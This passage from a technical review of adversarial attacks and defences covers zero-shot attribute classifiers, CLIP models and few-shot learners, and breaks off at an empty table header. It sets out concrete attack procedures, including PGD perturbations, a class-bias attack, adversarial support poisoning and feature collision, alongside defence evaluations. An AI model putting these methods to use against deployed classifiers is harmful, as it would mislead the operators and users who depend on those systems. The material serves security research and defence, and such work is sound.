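For two of the three models, resetting γ helped a good deal on AWA2, somewhat on CUB and little on SUN. For the third, ZeroMamba, it recovered almost nothing on any dataset. The ordinary attack cut the area under ZeroMamba's seen–unseen curve on AWA2 from 63.4% to 0.8%, so its success on that model was not just the result of a poorly set γ.

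ZeroMamba may be a special case for reasons unrelated to its design. The copy that Peng and colleagues attacked was weaker than the published one, with a harmonic mean of 65.2% on clean CUB images, against the 74.2% that *ZeroMamba* reports. The two also used different offsets. The developers add 0.3, 0.35 and 0.98 to the unseen scores for CUB, SUN and AWA2, which is equivalent to subtracting those amounts from the seen scores, whereas the 2025 paper lists offsets of 0.0 or 0.1. The 2025 paper rounds its offsets to one decimal place, which is too coarse to show a shift if this model's scores are plain cosines.

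### Did the images really go to unseen classes?

Peng and colleagues inferred that the model labelled nearly every image as an unseen class from a seen accuracy of zero and an unseen accuracy above zero, without counting the labels. The accuracies don't establish this, because images from seen classes could have been mislabelled as other seen classes.

The published accuracies do allow a firmer inference, because γ cannot change the order among seen classes. If a photograph of a horse is labelled "horse" at γ = 0.8 but mislabelled at γ = 3.8, "horse" still scores above every other seen class, so the wrong label must be an unseen class. On AWA2, ReZSL correctly labelled 35.9% of attacked seen-class images at γ = 0.8 and none at the original offset of 3.8. At least 35.9% of those images therefore received an unseen label at the original offset, compared with the 20% expected if the attack had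 assigned wrong labels at random.

PSVMA gives nearly the same lower limit on AWA2, 36.6%. After ten steps the limits rise to 46.7% for ReZSL and 46.9% for PSVMA. So on AWA2 these two models sent seen-class images to unseen classes well above chance, the reverse of what the 2020 experiment found on the same dataset. The limits are less informative on the other datasets. On CUB the limit exceeds the 25% expected by chance only for PSVMA after ten steps, at 27.4%, and on SUN it never reaches the 10% expected there. The true shares could be much higher, but finding them would require counting the predictions.

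Images of unseen classes have no comparable limit. ReZSL mislabelled 62.5% of them on AWA2 at the original offset, and the wrong labels could have been seen or unseen classes. Lowering γ to 0.8 moved a further 6% from the right label to a seen class.

### What the attack was aiming at

The loss that an attack maximises should match the rule that the system uses to choose a label. The two don't match in the formula that Peng and colleagues print for the generalized setting, because the attack maximises the cross-entropy over the scores of all classes without subtracting γ, but they subtract γ when they evaluate the result.

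This mismatch probably accounts for much of the surviving accuracy on unseen classes. For a photograph of a zebra, an unseen class, the quickest way to raise the loss is usually to raise the score of a seen class such as "horse", which is already high. The offset then subtracts several points from "horse", and "zebra" may again have the highest score. Including the offset in the attack's loss would remove the advantage of targeting "horse", and the attack could raise the score of another unseen class instead.

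The choice of labels in the attack's loss affects whether the attack disrupts the comparison among unseen classes. When the loss covered only unseen classes, five attack steps reduced ReZSL's accuracy on unseen AWA2 images from 68.0% to 0. When the loss covered all classes, a system restricted to unseen classes would still have labelled at least 37.5% of the attacked images correctly, since accuracy on unseen classes can only rise as γ increases.

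The seen-class figures are harder to explain. An attack on the raw scores should be strongest when γ is zero, yet accuracy recovered when γ was close to zero. On CUB the best offset after five steps was 0.0 to one decimal place, and ReZSL still labelled 17.4% of unseen-class and 17.3% of seen-class images correctly. A loss that included the original γ would fit the seen-class figures better. The attack would then raise "zebra" only to within a few points of "horse", and lowering γ would restore "horse". But such a loss should also have removed the accuracy on unseen classes. Either the experiments used a different loss from the printed one, or the attack fell well short of full strength.

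Another sign of this is that the area under the curve sometimes grew with more attack steps. On AWA2, ReZSL's area rose from 15.2% after five steps to 17.7% after ten, and PSVMA's rose from 14.9% to 19.3%. An attack that was effective at every offset would have made the area smaller.

### The class-bias attack

Peng and colleagues responded to the recovery with a second attack, which they call the Class-Bias Enhancing Attack. It uses the same step-by-step procedure with a different loss:

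L = (average cosine with all seen classes) − (average cosine with all unseen classes)

Raising L makes the image resemble the seen classes more and the unseen classes less. L does not include the correct label, so the attacker does not need to know what the image shows.

At first it is puzzling that such an attack should harm seen classes, since it lifts "horse" along with the others. The formula explains it. Let t be the image's estimated attributes, scaled to length 1, and let m_S and m_U be the averages of the seen and the unseen classes' attribute lists, each list scaled the same way. Every cosine is then a plain dot product, and

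L = t · m_S − t · m_U = t · (m_S − m_U)

The vector m_S − m_U depends only on the list of classes, so the attack pushes the estimated attributes of every image in the same direction. If it succeeded completely, all images would have the same estimate, and so the same best seen class and the same best unseen class. No value of γ could then recover much accuracy. On AWA2, a system that gives every image the same label is right on either 2.5% of seen-class images or 10% of unseen-class images, averaged over classes, but not both.

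The results come close to that. After five steps, ReZSL's best harmonic mean on AWA2 was 4.1%, with 5.9% accuracy on unseen classes and 3.2% on seen classes. The area under its curve was 0.4%, compared with 15.2% under the ordinary attack and 62.1% on clean images. After ten steps, the accuracies fell to 4.8% and 2.0%. For PSVMA, five steps left an area of 1.3% on AWA2 and at most 0.2% on the other two datasets. The new attack added little on ZeroMamba, where both attacks left an area of 0.8% on AWA2.

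The class-bias attack removes the accuracy that resetting γ could restore, at least for ReZSL and PSVMA. It is much less clear that it does so by driving images into seen classes, as its name suggests. If the attack had increased the lead of the best seen score over the best unseen score, the best γ should have risen, but for ReZSL on AWA2 it fell from 3.8 to −0.2. The attack's loss uses the average scores of the forty seen and ten unseen classes, while the system compares only the best score on each side, so the gap between the averages can grow while the gap between the best scores shrinks. The best γ is a weak guide because accuracy is so low at every setting. Still, if the typical lead was near zero, a system that kept its original offset of 3.8 would probably have given most of these images an unseen label. Peng and colleagues report the attack's results only at the best γ, so its effect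 at the original offset is unknown.

They also attacked the attribute estimates directly, by maximising how much the attack changed them. When they required the label to stay the same, ReZSL's average squared error on the attributes of seen AWA2 animals still doubled after five steps, from 0.0114 to 0.0238. Without that requirement it reached 0.0370. A model can thus keep the right label while its estimates of attributes such as stripes, hooves and horns become much less accurate. This matters to anyone who uses the attributes to explain the label, and it means an unchanged label is poor evidence that an image has not been tampered with.

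### Why resetting the offset is not a defence

The experiment used the true label of every attacked test image to choose the new γ, which was the value with the highest harmonic mean on those images. A system under attack would not have these labels, so it could not protect itself by lowering γ in this way.

Developers also tune the original offset on labelled images, but those are clean and much like the images the system will receive in ordinary use. An attacker can act after the developer has fixed γ. The best γ also changes with the attack. For ReZSL on AWA2, it was 3.0 after one attack step, 0.8 after five and 0.3 after ten. To choose γ, an operator would have to know how strong the attack was, and the values would differ again for a different set of classes.

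Real traffic would also mix clean and attacked images. An offset of 0.8 would bring back some of the bias that the offset of 3.8 was meant to remove, so clean photographs of zebras would more often be classified as horses. Applying the lower value only to attacked images would require a reliable way to detect them. Even using the correct labels, resetting the offset achieved a harmonic mean of at most about 34% after five steps, less than half the clean figure.

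If the operator switched to γ = 0.8, an informed attacker could include 0.8 in the loss and compute new perturbations. Peng and colleagues did not optimise the attacked images for each γ, so their curve for the ordinary attack shows how a fixed set of images scores under different offsets. A stricter test would run a fresh attack at every γ, with that γ in the loss, and plot the resulting accuracies. The area under that curve would measure a model's robustness over all balances between seen and unseen classes. If each attack were at least as strong as the original, this area could not exceed the published one.

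The same caution applies to gates that separate seen from unseen inputs before classifying them. The plain offset is such a gate, because it compares the seen lead with a threshold. A separately trained gate uses some other measure of unfamiliarity instead of the lead, and an attacker with white-box access could target that measure. Peng and colleagues did not test a system with a separately trained gate.

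## How well do image–text models such as CLIP resist attack on classes they were not hardened for?

Without hardening, CLIP has almost no resistance to attack, even at a budget of 1/255. It scores every class in the same way, so it has no calibration offset for an attack to exploit or an operator to reset. Some researchers harden the image encoder by fine-tuning it on attacked images. The best hardened models of 2026 label about a third of attacked images correctly at a budget of 2/255, averaged over many datasets, but they do much worse on fine-grained classes that were not used in the hardening. Other researchers leave CLIP unchanged and try to undo the attack on each incoming image. They report much higher accuracies, up to 81% at 4/255, but mostly against attackers who do not know about the defence. In the few tests where the attacker did know, accuracy fell to between 1% and 18%.

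### Why one step per colour value is enough

At CLIP's usual input size, 224 by 224 pixels, an image has 150,528 colour values. Suppose an attacker wants the correct class c to lose to class j. What matters is the lead s_c − s_j, where each s is the cosine between the image's vector and the vector of that class's sentence. For a small budget ε, the most an attacker can take off the lead is approximately

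ε · Σᵢ |∂(s_c − s_j)/∂xᵢ|

where the sum runs over all the colour values xᵢ. Each value contributes very little, but the attacker can push every one of them in the harmful direction, and 150,528 small contributions add up.

The correct class's lead in cosine similarity is also small to begin with. CLIP turns cosines into probabilities by dividing them by a temperature, typically 0.01 (Su and Balogh, 2025, *ATAC*), and exponentiating. A lead of only 0.02 therefore makes CLIP favour the correct class over its rival by e², or about 7.4 to 1, so an answer can look confident even when the margin is very thin. CLIP learned from ordinary web images, so its training did nothing to protect that margin against deliberate changes.

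How well an adversarial perturbation works depends heavily on the exact model it was made for. In *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable*, Fu, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested four versions of CLIP with different image encoders, each on images attacked using the other three, at a perturbation size of 1/255. The version with the ViT-B/32 encoder lost no more than about 20% in accuracy on several of the eight datasets. This gives an operator little protection, because OpenAI has published the weights, and an attacker who guesses the right version has white-box access.

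### When the operator writes the label list

An ordinary classifier has a fixed list of labels, but a CLIP operator can add a new one at any time by typing it. An attacker may therefore have to alter an image without knowing which labels the model will choose from.

Stanislav Fort's *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime* tested CLIP's resistance to attack in January 2021, a week after OpenAI unveiled the model. Given only the class names, CLIP reached 87.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Fort adjusted a photograph's pixels towards a chosen wrong class, and typically needed fewer than 100 steps to make CLIP give that class a probability above 90%.

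Fort then swapped the class names for related ones, such as "kitty" for "cat" and "hound" for "dog", and the same altered images still fooled CLIP. It classified an airplane altered towards "frog" as "toad". The attack also worked when the class names were replaced with long descriptions, though to a much lesser extent. CLIP matched an airplane altered towards "deer" with "animal that lives in the forest and has antlers", and matched the original photograph with "vehicle that flies in the air".

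Fort concluded that, to CLIP, the altered image resembles the broad concept of the wrong class and does not depend on a quirk of one label. This fits how CLIP works, since its text encoder gives related phrases similar vectors, so an image that has moved close to "frog" is usually close to "toad" as well. The post gives examples but no success rates for the renamed lists, and Fort did not fix a perturbation budget.

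An attack can also work without labels. Su and Balogh ran a version of PGD that only pushes the image's vector as far as possible from its original position. At 4/255 it cut plain CLIP's average accuracy on six datasets from about 61% to 10%, while ordinary PGD, which uses the correct label, cut it to 0.03%. The effect depended partly on the label list. Accuracy was still 25% on STL-10, which has ten broad classes such as birds and trucks, but only 3.5% on 102 kinds of flower and 0.6% on 100 types of aircraft. When the labels are far apart, the image's vector has to move further before a wrong label becomes the nearest.

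### Adversarial fine-tuning

Renaming the classes is not a defence, so most work on CLIP's robustness changes the image encoder. The basic method is TeCoA, which Mao, Geng and colleagues introduced in 2022. It applies adversarial training to a model that has already finished its ordinary training:

1. Write one sentence for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and compute the vectors with CLIP's text encoder, which stays fixed from then on.
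2. Take a batch of ImageNet photographs and run a short PGD attack on each one, using the current image encoder. Xing and colleagues used two steps at ε = 1/255.
3. Adjust the weights of the image encoder so that each attacked photograph matches the sentence for its true class better than the other 999.
4. Repeat with new photographs. The attacks have to start afresh each time, because the encoder has changed.
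5. Test the encoder on other datasets, such as flowers, textures or satellite images. Write new sentences for their classes, and attack the test images using the hardened encoder.

In symbols, the training solves

min_θ E [ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

where θ stands for the image encoder's weights, f_θ for the encoder, δ for the perturbation and L for the cross-entropy loss over the class sentences. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. (Poisoned examples, which corrupt the data a classifier learns from, are a matter for the next section.)

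Su and Balogh say this kind of training takes too much compute to be practical for very large models, but it takes little for the small version of CLIP that most studies use. Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026), in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, timed TeCoA at 4.1 hours on two consumer graphics cards.

In this literature, an "unseen" class is one absent from the hardening data, even if CLIP often encountered it in pretraining. The test therefore measures whether robustness extends from the hardened classes to others that CLIP can already recognize. For models hardened on ImageNet, some test sets do not meet even this weaker standard. Xing and colleagues point out that ImageNet-Sketch uses exactly the 1,000 ImageNet classes, ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions) uses 200 of them, and ObjectNet (oddly posed objects) shares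 113 of its 313 classes with ImageNet.

### What each method holds fixed

Hardening CLIP on ImageNet lowers its clean accuracy on other datasets. In experiments by Xing and colleagues, TeCoA reduced average clean accuracy on 14 other datasets from 62.0% to 51.4%. Later methods try to limit this loss by keeping some aspect of the model close to its original state.

Like TeCoA, PMG-AFT trains on ImageNet labels, but it also penalizes the encoder when the probabilities for the class sentences drift from those of the original CLIP. FARE attacks each photograph by pushing its vector away from the clean photograph's vector, then trains the encoder to bring the two together, without using labels or sentences. AdvFLYP, which Xing and colleagues published in April 2026, keeps CLIP's original training recipe but uses a million image–caption pairs from the web instead of ImageNet. It trains the encoder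 to match each attacked image with its own caption among the 256 in the batch. A fuller version adds penalties for drift in both the vectors and the probabilities.

Xing and colleagues retrained all four methods at 1/255 and tested them on the same 14 datasets. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Held near the original CLIP | Clean | AutoAttack, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | – | 62.0 | 0.05 |
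| TeCoA | Text encoder only | 51.4 | 32.2 |
| PMG-AFT | Text encoder, class probabilities | 54.3 | 33.9 |
| FARE | Text encoder, image vectors | 59.5 | 21.0 |
| AdvFLYP | Text encoder, training recipe | 54.3 | 34.9 |
| AdvFLYP, full version | All of the above | 55.8 | 37.7 |

When Xing and colleagues trained the text encoder in the full version of AdvFLYP instead of keeping it fixed, clean accuracy fell by 2.0 points and accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 3.9. The hardening also protects much less against perturbations larger than those used in training. The full version's accuracy under attack dropped from 37.7% at the training size to 20.4% at 2/255 and 4.0% at 4/255.

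The ranking is less stable than it appears in the table, because each group retrains competing methods with its own settings. Cui and colleagues hardened models at 2/255 and found FARE ahead of TeCoA under attack, by 29.3% to 26.3%. They also compared the methods on a different CLIP encoder after training them all on the same three million web captions. In this comparison, AdvFLYP's robust accuracy was 29.0%, behind FARE (30.1%) and PMG-AFT (32.5%), so some of its earlier lead may have come from the training data, which the other methods can also use.

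Cui and colleagues offer a geometric account of what the penalties protect. Let Δr be the difference between the hardened encoder's vector for an attacked image and the original encoder's vector for the clean one. The lead of class i over class j then changes by

(s_i − s_j) · Δr

where s_i and s_j are now the vectors of the two class sentences. FARE-style matching penalises drift equally in all directions, including many that separate no classes at all. PMG-AFT-style matching concentrates the penalty on directions that separate two candidate sentences, and weights each pair by the probabilities that the original CLIP gave them. If the candidates are ImageNet classes, this does little to protect the direction that separates one make of car from another, which is exactly what a new dataset may need.

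Their own method, TRAG, looks for directions beyond the given sentences. It makes small changes to the word vectors of each ImageNet class name, records which way the sentence's vector moves, and penalises drift along those directions. The benefit was modest, with TRAG reaching 59.6% clean and 35.1% robust accuracy, compared with 58.7% and 34.4% for plain vector matching and 54.8% and 34.9% for probability matching in the same training set-up. Across the three penalties, clean accuracy varied by almost five points and robust accuracy by less than one.

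### Defences that act when the image arrives

Hardening always reduces clean accuracy, so many recent papers leave CLIP's weights unchanged. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, a 2026 overview, separates methods that adapt parameters at test time from methods that change no parameters.

Prompt tuning belongs to the adapting group. R-TPT, a 2025 method, makes dozens of altered copies of each image, such as crops and flips. It adjusts the vectors of the words around the class name until the predictions are more confident, then combines the predictions, giving less weight to copies that look like outliers. This is slow, taking 916 seconds for 1,000 images in Su and Balogh's measurements, against 3.6 for plain CLIP. The tuning also seems to contribute very little. In *Beyond False Stability*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) found that weighted averaging over the copies gave 61.6% accuracy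 on attacked images without tuning, compared with 61.9% for R-TPT with tuning.

In counter-perturbation, the defender also perturbs the incoming image. The 2025 method TTC uses PGD to move the image's vector as far as possible from its starting point, on the theory that an attack has put it in a bad region. TTC has no information about which direction leads to the correct class. To limit harm to clean images, it first adds faint noise and checks whether the vector moves unusually little, which is often a sign of attack. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (Kim and Um, 2026) extends this with MAC, which uses several altered copies of the image and adjusts the strength of the counter-perturbation to the apparent damage in each copy.

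Purification tries to remove the attack instead of countering it. CLIPure purifies the image's vector, using either a diffusion model (a network trained to remove noise) or a simpler rule based on cosine similarity. Su and Balogh's ATAC flips and rotates the image, measures how its vector shifts, and corrects the vector if the shifts agree in direction. Their main comparison leaves out CLIPure. *Backdoor as Probe*, a paper from September 2026, uses a planted backdoor, a kind of trap that a later section covers.

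### Did the attacker know about the defence?

The most striking results come from *ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, August 2026). The defence adds random noise at two strengths to estimate how far an attack has moved the image's vector. It then averages the vectors of ten noisy copies and moves the original vector past that average. On 12 datasets it scored 58.5% at 1/255, 61.0% at 4/255 and 59.8% at 16/255, with 65.4% on clean images. TeCoA scored 26.4%, 4.7% and 0.1% in the same test.

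The attacker in this test computed every perturbation on plain CLIP without knowing about the correction that would follow, which explains why a budget 16 times larger did no more harm. The paper justifies this assumption by arguing that attackers can download CLIP but cannot see what an operator has added to it. That is true of some attackers, but it is a weak basis for a security claim because the code for the defence is also public. *TAME* (2026), a prompt-tuning defence, similarly assumes that the attacker knows the model's weights and alters the images before the defence runs.

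*Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026) lists AutoAttack among adaptive attacks, but AutoAttack adapts only its own search. When a tester runs it on plain CLIP and passes the resulting images to the defence, it uses no more information about the defence than PGD would. ReACT-CLIP's 60.8% under AutoAttack at 4/255 was measured this way.

Untargeted attacks can even help the defence. ATAC averaged 80.9% accuracy on attacked images across 13 datasets, while plain CLIP averaged 62.6% on clean ones. On Country211, where the task is to name the country where a photograph was taken, ATAC was right on 65.6% of attacked images and 16.5% of clean ones. Su and Balogh explain that an untargeted attack uses the correct label to decide which way to push the image. The push therefore contains a clue to that label, and a defence that reverses it can correctly classify images that CLIP got wrong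 even before the attack. Under targeted attacks, which do not use the correct label, ATAC's accuracy on six datasets fell from 81.4% to 35.4%.

The ReACT-CLIP paper reports the same effect in two earlier defences that use noisy copies. With strong settings, accuracy under the strongest attack reached 85.3%, compared with CLIP's 66.5% on clean images. Nearly all the excess came from images that CLIP had misclassified before the attack. The defences corrected almost none of these without an attack, but tens of thousands under attack. At the published settings of DefendCLIP, one of the two defences, the inflation was 3.7 points at 1/255 and 4.5 points at 4/255. The remedy, similar to the one Yucel and colleagues used for attribute models, is to attack only the images that the model classifies correctly. ReACT-CLIP's own figures follow this rule, so the remaining weakness of its evaluation is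 that the attacker does not know about the defence.

Two groups did test their defences against an informed attacker. Su and Balogh gave the attacker every detail of ATAC. Their stronger attack triggers the correction and searches for a perturbation that leaves the corrected answer wrong, averaging over the flipped and rotated copies. They also attacked TTC with a method its developers had designed. Kim and Um attacked MAC through all its steps, using smooth approximations for those with no useful gradient. The figures are average accuracies in per cent at 4/255.

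| Defence | Datasets | Attacker unaware of the defence | Attacker informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 6 | 16.5 | 1.3 |
| ATAC | 6 | 76.7 | 7.2 |
| MAC | 10 | 45.2 | 17.5 |

In the same test, Kim and Um report 36.2% for R-TPT, above MAC, but the attack targets MAC, so R-TPT was not tested there against an attack designed to defeat it. Su and Balogh note that their attack takes longer against ATAC than against TTC (0.65 seconds per image compared with 0.15), but the extra time is unlikely to deter an attacker.

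These tests of ATAC and MAC come from the papers that proposed them, and no outside group appears to have repeated them. A better attack could only lower the figures, so they are upper limits on what the defences can withstand. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025), which proposes another counter-perturbation method, acknowledges that existing test-time defences remain vulnerable to attacks designed around them. ReACT-CLIP looks vulnerable to such attacks too, because an attacker can compute gradients through all its steps (adding noise, averaging and moving a vector) except the yes-or-no decision on whether to correct.

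### From hardened classes to new ones

The tester of a hardened model attacks the same system that the operator will use, so the attacker is informed by default. Cui and colleagues published the newest figures in October 2026. They hardened TRAG separately at each budget and averaged the results over 16 datasets, including ImageNet.

| Budget | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
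| 1/255 | 63.7 | 44.4 |
| 2/255 | 59.6 | 35.1 |
| 3/255 | 56.4 | 28.1 |
| 4/255 | 54.6 | 22.2 |

Plain CLIP's clean accuracy on these datasets was 65.6%. At 4/255, TRAG is somewhat more robust than MAC against an informed attacker, but the two were tested on different datasets, and MAC loses almost no clean accuracy. A larger image encoder helps more than any change of method. With ViT-L/14, TRAG reached 70.8% clean accuracy and 49.5% robust accuracy at 2/255. Cui and colleagues used two of AutoAttack's four attacks, with 20 steps each, so the full suite might lower the robust accuracy a little.

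An average across datasets can overstate robustness on new classes, because some datasets are much easier. At 2/255, PMG-AFT scored 32.1% on attacked ImageNet images and an average of 33.1% on the 13 datasets that are not versions of ImageNet. It scored 76.8% on STL-10, whose ten broad classes nearly all have relatives in ImageNet, and 3.2% on types of aircraft.

A fairer comparison uses new datasets on which plain CLIP is about as accurate as it is on ImageNet. The four that fit are CIFAR-100 (everyday objects and animals), Flowers102, Stanford Cars and SUN397 (scenes). Plain CLIP's clean accuracy on them averages 61.9%, the same as on ImageNet. The table averages the published results at 2/255 over these four datasets.

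| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | Four new datasets, clean | Four new datasets, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 61.9 | 0.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 |
| TeCoA | 55.7 | 23.3 | 39.2 | 15.4 |
| PMG-AFT | 61.2 | 32.1 | 44.8 | 19.3 |
| FARE | 56.9 | 23.8 | 52.6 | 17.9 |
| TRAG | 71.2 | 41.5 | 52.7 | 21.5 |

In this comparison, robust accuracy drops from ImageNet to the new datasets by a quarter for FARE, a third for TeCoA, 40% for PMG-AFT and almost half for TRAG. TRAG, the newest method, beats PMG-AFT by 9.4 points on attacked images from ImageNet, where it was trained, but by only 2.2 points on the new datasets. Its clean accuracy on ImageNet also rose above plain CLIP's, so the hardening taught it ImageNet's classes as well. The true drop for wholly new classes is probably larger, since CIFAR-100 shares animals such as lions and tigers with ImageNet. The most extreme case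 is cars, where TeCoA reduced clean accuracy from 58.6% to 25.3% and attacks reduced it further to 6.1%.

Hardened models also do worse on unfamiliar kinds of pictures of the classes they were hardened for. Xing and colleagues tested PMG-AFT on versions of ImageNet under a PGD attack at 1/255. It scored 39.4% on the ordinary test images and 25.1% on sketches of the same 1,000 classes, a drop roughly in line with plain CLIP's on sketches. It scored 9.6% on ObjectNet and 3.0% on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that standard models get wrong. These drops are proportionally far steeper than plain CLIP's without an attack, which scored 59.8% on the ordinary test images and 33.3% and 29.7% on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A respectively. A flower or satellite dataset differs from ImageNet in both its classes and the look of its pictures, so its low scores cannot be attributed to the classes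 alone.

Broader hardening data seems to help. AdvFLYP, which trained on web captions, did worse than PMG-AFT on attacked ImageNet images (31.2% against 39.4%) but better on the 14 other datasets (39.2% against 35.9%). Its accuracy also rose steadily as Xing and colleagues trained it on more image–caption pairs. The June paper by Malik and colleagues includes DeltaCLIP-L, which was adversarially trained on DataComp-1B, a web collection of over a billion image–caption pairs. Under PGD at 4/255, it scored 49.9% on eight specialised datasets, while a FARE model hardened on ImageNet scored 25.9%. However, DataComp-1B probably included many of the test classes.

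## What can an attacker do when each class has only a few examples?

An attacker can alter either the query or the labelled examples that define a class, and both attacks work well against undefended few-shot classifiers. PGD at 8/255 reduced the accuracy of three standard learners to zero, and altering a fifth of the labelled examples cut another learner's average accuracy from 65% to 21%. Altered examples are easier to defend against than altered queries. For many inputs, certified methods can guarantee that the predicted label will not change as long as fewer than half of each class's examples are altered. These methods cannot protect a class that has only one or two examples, and they do not defend against altered queries.

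### Attacks on the query

A few-shot classifier contains an ordinary network trained on many examples of other classes, so PGD works on a query as it does on any image. In *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning*, Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein (2019) attacked the prototypical network, R2-D2 and MetaOptNet with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. The last two keep the network fixed and fit a small linear classifier to the vectors of the support set. With five examples per class, the three learners labelled 70% to 78% of clean miniImageNet queries correctly and 0.00% of attacked ones. The results were the same on CIFAR-FS, another set of small photographs.

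MetaOptNet fails even though it fits its linear classifier with a support vector machine, which keeps the border between two classes as far as possible from the examples on either side. This margin is a distance between vectors, and a tiny change to the pixels can move a query's vector across it. Goldblum and colleagues concluded that a robust final step cannot protect a network that was not itself trained to resist attack.

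Extra examples don't help much either. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tested a detector that flags images that look different from a few normal examples. The detector's AUROC is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen abnormal image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 50%. After a PGD attack at 8/255, the AUROC on one dataset was 21.2% with one normal example and 24.4% with eight, which means the detector usually scored the abnormal image as less suspicious than the normal one.

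### How one altered example moves a class

An attacker can also alter the support set. Suppose a network turns each photograph into just two numbers, and the horse prototype is at (0, 0). Five zebra photographs have the vectors (3, 0), (5, 0), (4, 1), (4, −1) and (4, 0), so the zebra prototype, their average, is (4, 0). An attacker alters the last photograph so that its vector moves five units further from the horse prototype, to (9, 0). The zebra prototype moves a fifth of that distance, to (5, 0). If that photograph had been the only zebra example, the prototype would have moved all five units, to (9, 0).

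The table shows what happens to two zebra queries that the attacker has not touched.

| Zebra support set | Zebra prototype | Typical query (4, 1): distance to horse / zebra | Unusual query (2.2, 1): distance to horse / zebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (4, 0) | 4.1 / 1.0, zebra | 2.4 / 2.1, zebra |
| Five examples, one altered | (5, 0) | 4.1 / 1.4, zebra | 2.4 / 3.0, horse |
| One example, altered | (9, 0) | 4.1 / 5.1, horse | 2.4 / 6.9, horse |

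With five examples, only the unusual zebra becomes a horse. With one, even the typical zebra does.

If a class has K examples and an attacker shifts T of them by a distance d in the same direction, the prototype moves by Td/K. The same attack would barely move the prototype of a class with a thousand examples, so in a system that combines common classes with newly added ones, the new classes are the easiest to displace. The attacker can also choose the direction. Moving the same photograph five units towards the horses, to (−1, 0), puts the zebra prototype at (3, 0), and the system then classifies some horses on the border as zebras. The attacker can therefore make the system misclassify queries from the small class or assign it queries from other classes.

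Five examples offer limited safety, because an attacker can make up for the extra examples by shifting one of them further. Moving one of the five photographs by 25 units would do the same damage as moving the only photograph by five.

### Adversarial support poisoning

Oldewage and colleagues turned this weakness into an optimised attack, adversarial support poisoning. It changes several support images at once, so that together they do the most damage:

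1. Collect the support set and some further labelled images of the same classes, called the seed queries.
2. Let the learner build its classifier from the support set, and measure its loss on the seed queries.
3. Trace the gradient of that loss back through the learner's adaptation to the pixels of the support images. Move those pixels a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and cut the change back to the budget ε.
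4. Repeat, 100 times in the main experiment, and leave the altered images in the support set under their correct labels.

In symbols, the attacker solves

max_δ L(f(x\*, g(x + δ, y)), y\*), with no pixel changed by more than ε

where x and y are the support images and their labels, x\* and y\* are the seed queries and theirs, g is the step that builds a classifier from the support set, and f is the resulting classifier. In an ordinary attack the classifier stays fixed while the input changes. Here the queries stay fixed and the classifier changes.

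Oldewage and colleagues mainly attacked Simple CNAPs, a learner that classifies by distance to prototypes and adjusts its network to each new task. They report similar outcomes for three other learners, including prototypical networks. They poisoned 20% of the examples in every class, with a budget of 5% of the colour range, or about 13/255. Their baseline was a swap attack, which places ordinary adversarial queries in the support set. The table gives accuracy in per cent on queries that were not used to make the attack.

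| Dataset | Clean support set | Swap attack | Adversarial support poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft types | 78.5 | 65.3 | 7.2 |
| Bird species | 71.4 | 50.6 | 8.9 |
| ImageNet | 52.2 | 42.8 | 14.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.5 | 25.0 | 7.7 |
| Handwritten digits | 90.3 | 85.8 | 68.9 |
| Average of all ten datasets | 65.3 | 51.2 | 21.3 |

The swap attack works for the reason shown in the vector example. A zebra photograph altered to resemble a horse, but still labelled "zebra", moves the zebra prototype towards the horses. The attack also takes much less computation, because the attacker does not need to trace gradients through the adaptation step.

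Joint optimisation lost its advantage when the attacker did not have the victim's exact network. In one test on CIFAR-100, Oldewage and colleagues poisoned half the support set using one version of a ResNet18 network, then gave the images to a learner built on another version. Accuracy fell from 40.1% to 28.9% with joint poisoning and to 29.9% with swapped images. On ImageNet, with a smaller budget, swapped images cut accuracy from 45.7% to 35.7%, while joint poisoning cut it only to 41.8%.

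The paper tests four remedies for the poor transfer. Relabelling the support set with the victim's own predictions before computing the attack worked best, lowering accuracy under joint poisoning to 19.2%. Swapped images were nearly as effective, lowering it to 21.4%. The CIFAR-100 tests also used a perturbation budget of 30% of the colour range, nearly ten times the field's usual 8/255. The paper calls this mostly imperceptible, but a discreet attacker would need a smaller budget and, without the victim's network, would probably achieve less.

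However, many operators build few-shot classifiers on a public encoder such as CLIP. An attacker can download the same encoder, so the attack doesn't have to transfer from a different one.

Support poisoning can also send one particular query to a label of the attacker's choice. Wang, Zou and Jia (2024), in *FCert*, test an older method called feature collision. To have a certain zebra photograph labelled "horse", the attacker alters a horse example so that its vector lands almost on top of the zebra's:

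min_δ ‖g(x_horse + δ) − g(x_zebra)‖ + λ‖δ‖

Here g is the encoder, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to keeping the change small. The altered example still looks like a horse and carries the right label, so a person checking the support set would find nothing wrong. If it is the only horse example, the horse prototype now lies at the targeted photograph's embedding.

### Why hardening on common classes may not protect new ones

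One defence against altered queries is to train the network adversarially on the common classes before adding the new ones. As with CLIP models hardened on ImageNet, this protection may not extend to differences the network didn't need to learn for the training classes, such as those between a zebra and an okapi.

Goldblum and colleagues measured how much protection carries over to new classes. They trained networks adversarially on all the training classes of miniImageNet at once, then built few-shot classifiers for new classes on top. They compared these with their own method, adversarial querying, which simulates learning new classes during training. Each round draws a small task from the training classes, adapts the network to clean support images, attacks the query images, and updates the network so that the adapted classifier resists the attack. The table gives accuracy in per cent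 with five examples per class and PGD at 8/255.

| Learner | Ordinary adversarial training: clean | Ordinary adversarial training: attacked | Adversarial querying: clean | Adversarial querying: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
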